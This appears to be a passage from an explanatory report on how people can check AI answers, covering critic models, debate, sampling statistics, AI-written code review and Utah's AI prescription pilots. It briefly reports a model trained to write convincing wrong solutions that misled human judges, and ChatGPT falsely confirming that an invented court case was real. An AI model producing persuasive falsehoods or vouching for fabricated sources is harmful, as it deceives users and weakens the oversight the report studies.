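If people skip checking because it takes effort, a tool that points out possible errors could help. In Saunders and colleagues (2022), people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that models caught more faults in programs than paid human reviewers did. The models also reported faults that did not exist, which could lead a person to change working code. People working with a model caught about as many faults as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

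These reviewers could read the summaries or the code and confirm each criticism. A user who can't do that has to decide whether to believe the critic, which is much like deciding whether to believe the original answer. Feigh cites a study in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

**Rewriting the justification.** Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of making justifications more useful to language-model judges without changing the answers. Their scoring gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the judge got right and wrong without the justification. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, across answers from three small models.

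| Change to the justification | Competition mathematics | School arithmetic | Academic knowledge | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | −0.3 to +2.8 | −4.0 to −1.5 | +0.9 to +2.9 | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| Numbered steps | −1.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to −1.7 | +0.2 to +3.7 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| Simpler language | −1.7 to +2.0 | −8.0 to −5.8 | 0.0 to +4.3 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
| Notes on disagreement with the model's other attempts | +2.4 to +6.1 | +2.7 to +8.3 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
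| Notes from a stronger model on doubtful claims | not tested | not tested | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

Making the text tidier or simpler did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic it always made judging worse. Comparing several attempts helped in mathematics, where an inconsistency often exposes a faulty step, but did not reliably help with factual questions, which needed information from outside the model.

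This information came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which checked each factual claim separately. A user could copy this method by asking a stronger model about individual claims instead of the whole answer. But the experiment used small models, so a much stronger one was available to check them. Someone already using the best available model has no stronger model to ask.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems in a way that a smaller model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*). People with limited time also became more accurate at judging these solutions. The researchers trained the same model to write convincing wrong solutions when told to, and people became less accurate at judging those. How far users can trust a clear step-by-step argument therefore depends on what the model was trained to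 use such arguments for.

In a debate, two models or people argue for different answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to follow the dispute. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

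Some of that improvement could come just from hearing an informed argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so hearing the opposing side helped.

Earlier results were less encouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave people arguments for two answers and a reply to each, and found no improvement. The format and what the judge can confirm both matter. In both of the successful experiments, debaters could quote the story and software marked which quotations were genuine, so a judge who had never read the story could fully trust part of the evidence. A genuine quotation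 from the design code would help in the same way in a dispute over whether a bridge calculation uses the right safety factor. But if the dispute is about whether that part of the code applies to this bridge, the judge again has to rely on whichever side sounds more convincing.

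## Whether weak checking limits deployment

Users who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to act on it. If most did, weak checking would keep language models out of the work that is hardest to check, but so far this has mostly not happened. Software companies have let people review less code, and lawyers have filed briefs they did not check. Whether weak checking *should* limit use depends on how often the model is wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

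### When relying on an answer pays

Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p. Acting on a right answer brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one brings a loss L, both compared with having no answer at all. Someone who acts on every answer gets, on average,

p × B − (1 − p) × L

If the model is right 80% of the time, and a right answer gains 100 while a wrong one loses 1,000, the average result is 80 − 200, a loss of 120 per answer. The model would have to be right about 91% of the time to break even.

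With a check, the user acts only on the answers that pass, but pays for every check:

p × TPR × B − (1 − p) × FPR × L − cost of the check

A check that costs 10 and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives 72 − 20 − 10, a gain of 42. If it accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, the result is 72 − 120 − 10, a loss of 58. With these stakes, using the model is better than doing without it only if the check accepts fewer than 31% of wrong answers. The physicians in the German study would have acted on 23 of 40 false research summaries, or about 58%, well above that limit.

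The same two checks give different results if the model is more reliable:

| Share of answers that are right | No check | Check that accepts 10% of wrong answers | Check that accepts 60% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −120 | +42 | −58 |
| 95% | +45 | +70.5 | +45.5 |
| 99% | +89 | +78.1 | +73.1 |

When the model is right 99% of the time, both checks make the user worse off, because they cost 10 and reject some good answers when there is little harm left to prevent. Even the better check stops being worthwhile at about 98% accuracy.

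A reliable model can therefore make up for weak checking, but the user has to know that it is reliable. If a model is right 80% of the time and the user believes it is right 95% of the time, the user expects to gain an average of 45 per answer but loses an average of 120.

### Is human checking the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking is now the main limit on what AI can add to the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow much more slowly. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

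Those who argue that weak checking limits deployment point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. This fits their theory, but mistakes in those products also did little harm, so the pattern doesn't show that easy checking was why they spread.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI output before they can check all of it. They argue that using unverified work becomes "privately rational" because a company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They think weak checking limits how much the output is worth rather than how much of it people use. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, since junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. They warn that having AI check AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots,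 which fits the evidence that leading models misjudge many of the same items.

Their paper presents a theoretical model, so its claims need outside evidence. Software development offers the most evidence, because companies record who wrote and reviewed each change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

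The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

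If these changes cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received written comments rose by about two-thirds. People carefully reviewed more pull requests than before, but a much smaller share of the total.

Review slowed the work somewhat. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones written without AI. But when reviewers could not keep up, the company handed more of the reviewing to AI, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

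Developers did not reverse a larger share of merged changes, and fixes soon after merging did not become more common. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence that thinner review did no harm, because developers reverse a faulty change only if someone notices the fault. The study by He and colleagues also had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

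The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many AI agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The loss of human review in these projects therefore seems concentrated among a few very productive contributors.

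Neither study shows how much useful software the extra code produced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

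| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from top to bottom to the human work that follows the writing of code, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and this human work is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. To see what this implies, suppose that one stage of production combines code and human effort with equal weight:

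output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, a 2.8-fold increase in code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This fits the idea that human work has become the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that checking in particular is the cause. People also have to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and find customers. Demand may be a limit too, since in four large app marketplaces the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, which may account for much of the benefit.

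Weak checking has not stopped people from using AI in software. It may be one reason why so much extra code has led to so few extra releases, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. But an organization can also respond to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less, as the company that He and colleagues studied did.

### Trusting a track record instead

Airline passengers and patients rely on others to establish that the aircraft or the doctor is reliable, rather than inspecting the wings or checking the doctor's reasoning themselves. On this view, users of a language model don't need to check individual answers either, provided that experts have checked enough of them.

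The number of answers to check follows from the same arithmetic as for software tests. If experts check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n when n is large. A model with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no errors in the sample.

To show that a model is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, experts would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding a single error. If they found one error, they would have to check about 4,700 answers in total.

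The last column below applies the decision rule to a clean record, with the error rate set as high as the bound allows. It gives the largest loss at which acting on unchecked answers still breaks even.

| Cases checked without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9% | 10 |
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 83 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 166 |
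| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In the example above, where a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, 32 cases without an error would be enough. The 80% model has less than a 0.1% chance of getting all 32 right. For moderate stakes, then, sampling is an effective, low-effort alternative to having every user check every answer. If an error could do a million times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might with a bridge, the same reasoning would require about three million cases.

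The calculation also holds only if the experts notice every error. If they notice half, a clean record of 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below 0.2%. The sample also has to resemble later use. If 30 of the 3,000 cases involve a rare type of problem, a clean record shows only that the model is wrong on less than about 10% of problems of that type, and people with rare problems are often the ones who most need help. A change in the model or in what people ask it can make the whole sample out of date.

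Could a model do most of the checking? Dorner and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how far a judge can stretch a small set of expert labels, even after the best possible correction for its errors. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', each expert label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers are, ρ² is at most 0.5, which is why such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. A task that needs 3,000 would still need roughly 1,500. (The proof concerns estimates of average accuracy, so it carries over to a clean record only approximately.)

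In tests with models from 2024, the benefit was usually well below a factor of two. In the exceptions, a leading model judged a much weaker one. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in principle make each expert label as informative as up to 20 labels without the judge. This may be possible where checking is much easier than solving, but the newest models are useful partly because they can do things that older ones can't.

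The proof covers only methods that are right on average. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in exchange for less random error, and the best version of their method had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative they tried. This improvement is useful, and it was largest when expert labels were scarce, but the method still needs experts.

Aircraft are also a weaker precedent for checking only a sample of answers than they first appear. Regulators want crash-causing failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not show this, so engineers test the parts, calculate how they could fail together and add independent backups. Nobody can yet analyze a language model part by part in this way. Doctors are a closer comparison, since examiners judge them on a sample of their work. But a popular model can give the same wrong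 answer to everyone who asks the same question, whereas different doctors make different mistakes.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a mix of checking and sampling in medicine. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements for approved companies, and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

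In the first pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Physicians are to review its decisions for the first 250 patients before they take effect and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals *in each drug class*, followed by a random check of about 10%. Counting each class separately would be much more likely to reveal that the AI handled one of them badly.

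The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefits yet either. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the cases. The state has begun an independent review.

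In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that goes further by letting the AI issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats acne and can choose only from a short list of topical medicines. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

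A hundred patients without an error would rule out error rates above 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above 0.6%. An AI that made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of passing the 100-patient stage without making one, and a 61% chance of getting through all 500. This test may be reasonable for acne, where a poor choice of cream usually does little lasting harm, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill.

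Utah is already extending the approach to three new pilots in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Checking therefore limits deployment in Utah, but only at the start and because the state requires it. The outcome after that depends on whether a few hundred reviewed cases are enough evidence for the drug in question.

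### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have relied on a model in court even when its answers were easy to check. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief against the airline Avianca citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. A search of any legal database would have shown within minutes that the case did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

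Such filings continued despite the publicity. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and by November 2025 it held more than 500. Many of the filings came from people without lawyers, who may have no subscription to a legal database and may not know that a model can invent a case. They also have the most to gain from AI, since their alternative is often no legal help.

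These counts leave out every filing with correct citations and every invented citation that nobody noticed, so they don't show how often AI gets citations wrong. They do show that an easy check doesn't protect people who don't expect to need it. Opposing lawyers and judges caught these errors because they had their own reasons to look up the cases, whereas a student or a patient usually has no opponent checking the answer.

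### Substitutes for checking every answer

When users can't check an answer, other measures can make them less likely to act on a wrong one or reduce the harm if they do. The table applies several of these measures to the 80% model, assuming a right answer gains 100 and a wrong one loses 1,000. The figures are invented to show how each measure works, so they don't show which is best.

| Measure | Assumption | Average result per question |
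|---|---|---|
| None | The user acts on every answer | −120 |
| Expert review | An expert charges 10 and accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | +42 |
| Restricted choices | The worst options are unavailable, so the loss falls to 200 and the benefit to 80 | +24 |
| Reversibility | The user notices three-quarters of the errors in time and undoes each for 50 | +22.5 |
| Abstention | Out of 100 questions, the model declines 15 it would get right and 15 it would get wrong | +15 |

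Expert review works only when experts have time for it. If the expert in the table charged 60, the result would be a loss of 8. At the software company, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge in AI-written code, and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

Restricting the model's choices is more dependable, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize an error. Doctronic's AI can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, so some of the worst mistakes are impossible even when its assessment of a case is badly wrong. But such rules often remove the freedom that gives a technical answer much of its value. For example, the Jacobian conjecture could not have been disproved by choosing from a list of approved polynomials.

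Software companies have been so willing to review less partly because they can easily undo changes. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of a program in minutes, whereas engineers cannot undo a bridge collapse. But users still have to notice that something is wrong. They notice a crash immediately, but may not notice for years that a program slightly miscalculates pensions.

To abstain, a model has to detect which of its answers are doubtful. Yin points out that formal checkers can report when they can't decide a question, whereas a language model that checks its own work tends to be confidently wrong. Doctronic's AI passes any problem it detects to a clinician, but this doesn't help with drug interactions it misses.

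Staged release limits how many people an unreliable system can harm before someone finds out. If experts reviewed the first ten answers from the 80% model, they would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one error. But rare errors may appear only after the reviewing has largely stopped, as the acne pilot shows.

Liability gives a company a reason to care whether its model's answers are right, although it does not itself make them more accurate. Suppose the company behind the 80% model had to compensate users for every loss. Users would then gain 80 per answer on average, while the company would pay out 200. No price would suit both sides, so the company would have to improve the model or withdraw it. Without liability, users who believed the model was right 95% of the time would pay up to 45 per answer, even though each answer would lose them 120 on average. This is why Catalini and colleagues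 want companies to bear the cost of rare but severe failures.

Utah has taken a step in this direction with a twelve-month agreement with Nolla Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But a patient would still have to discover the error and show that it caused the harm. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that, mostly because the question has not yet been brought to them, courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility.
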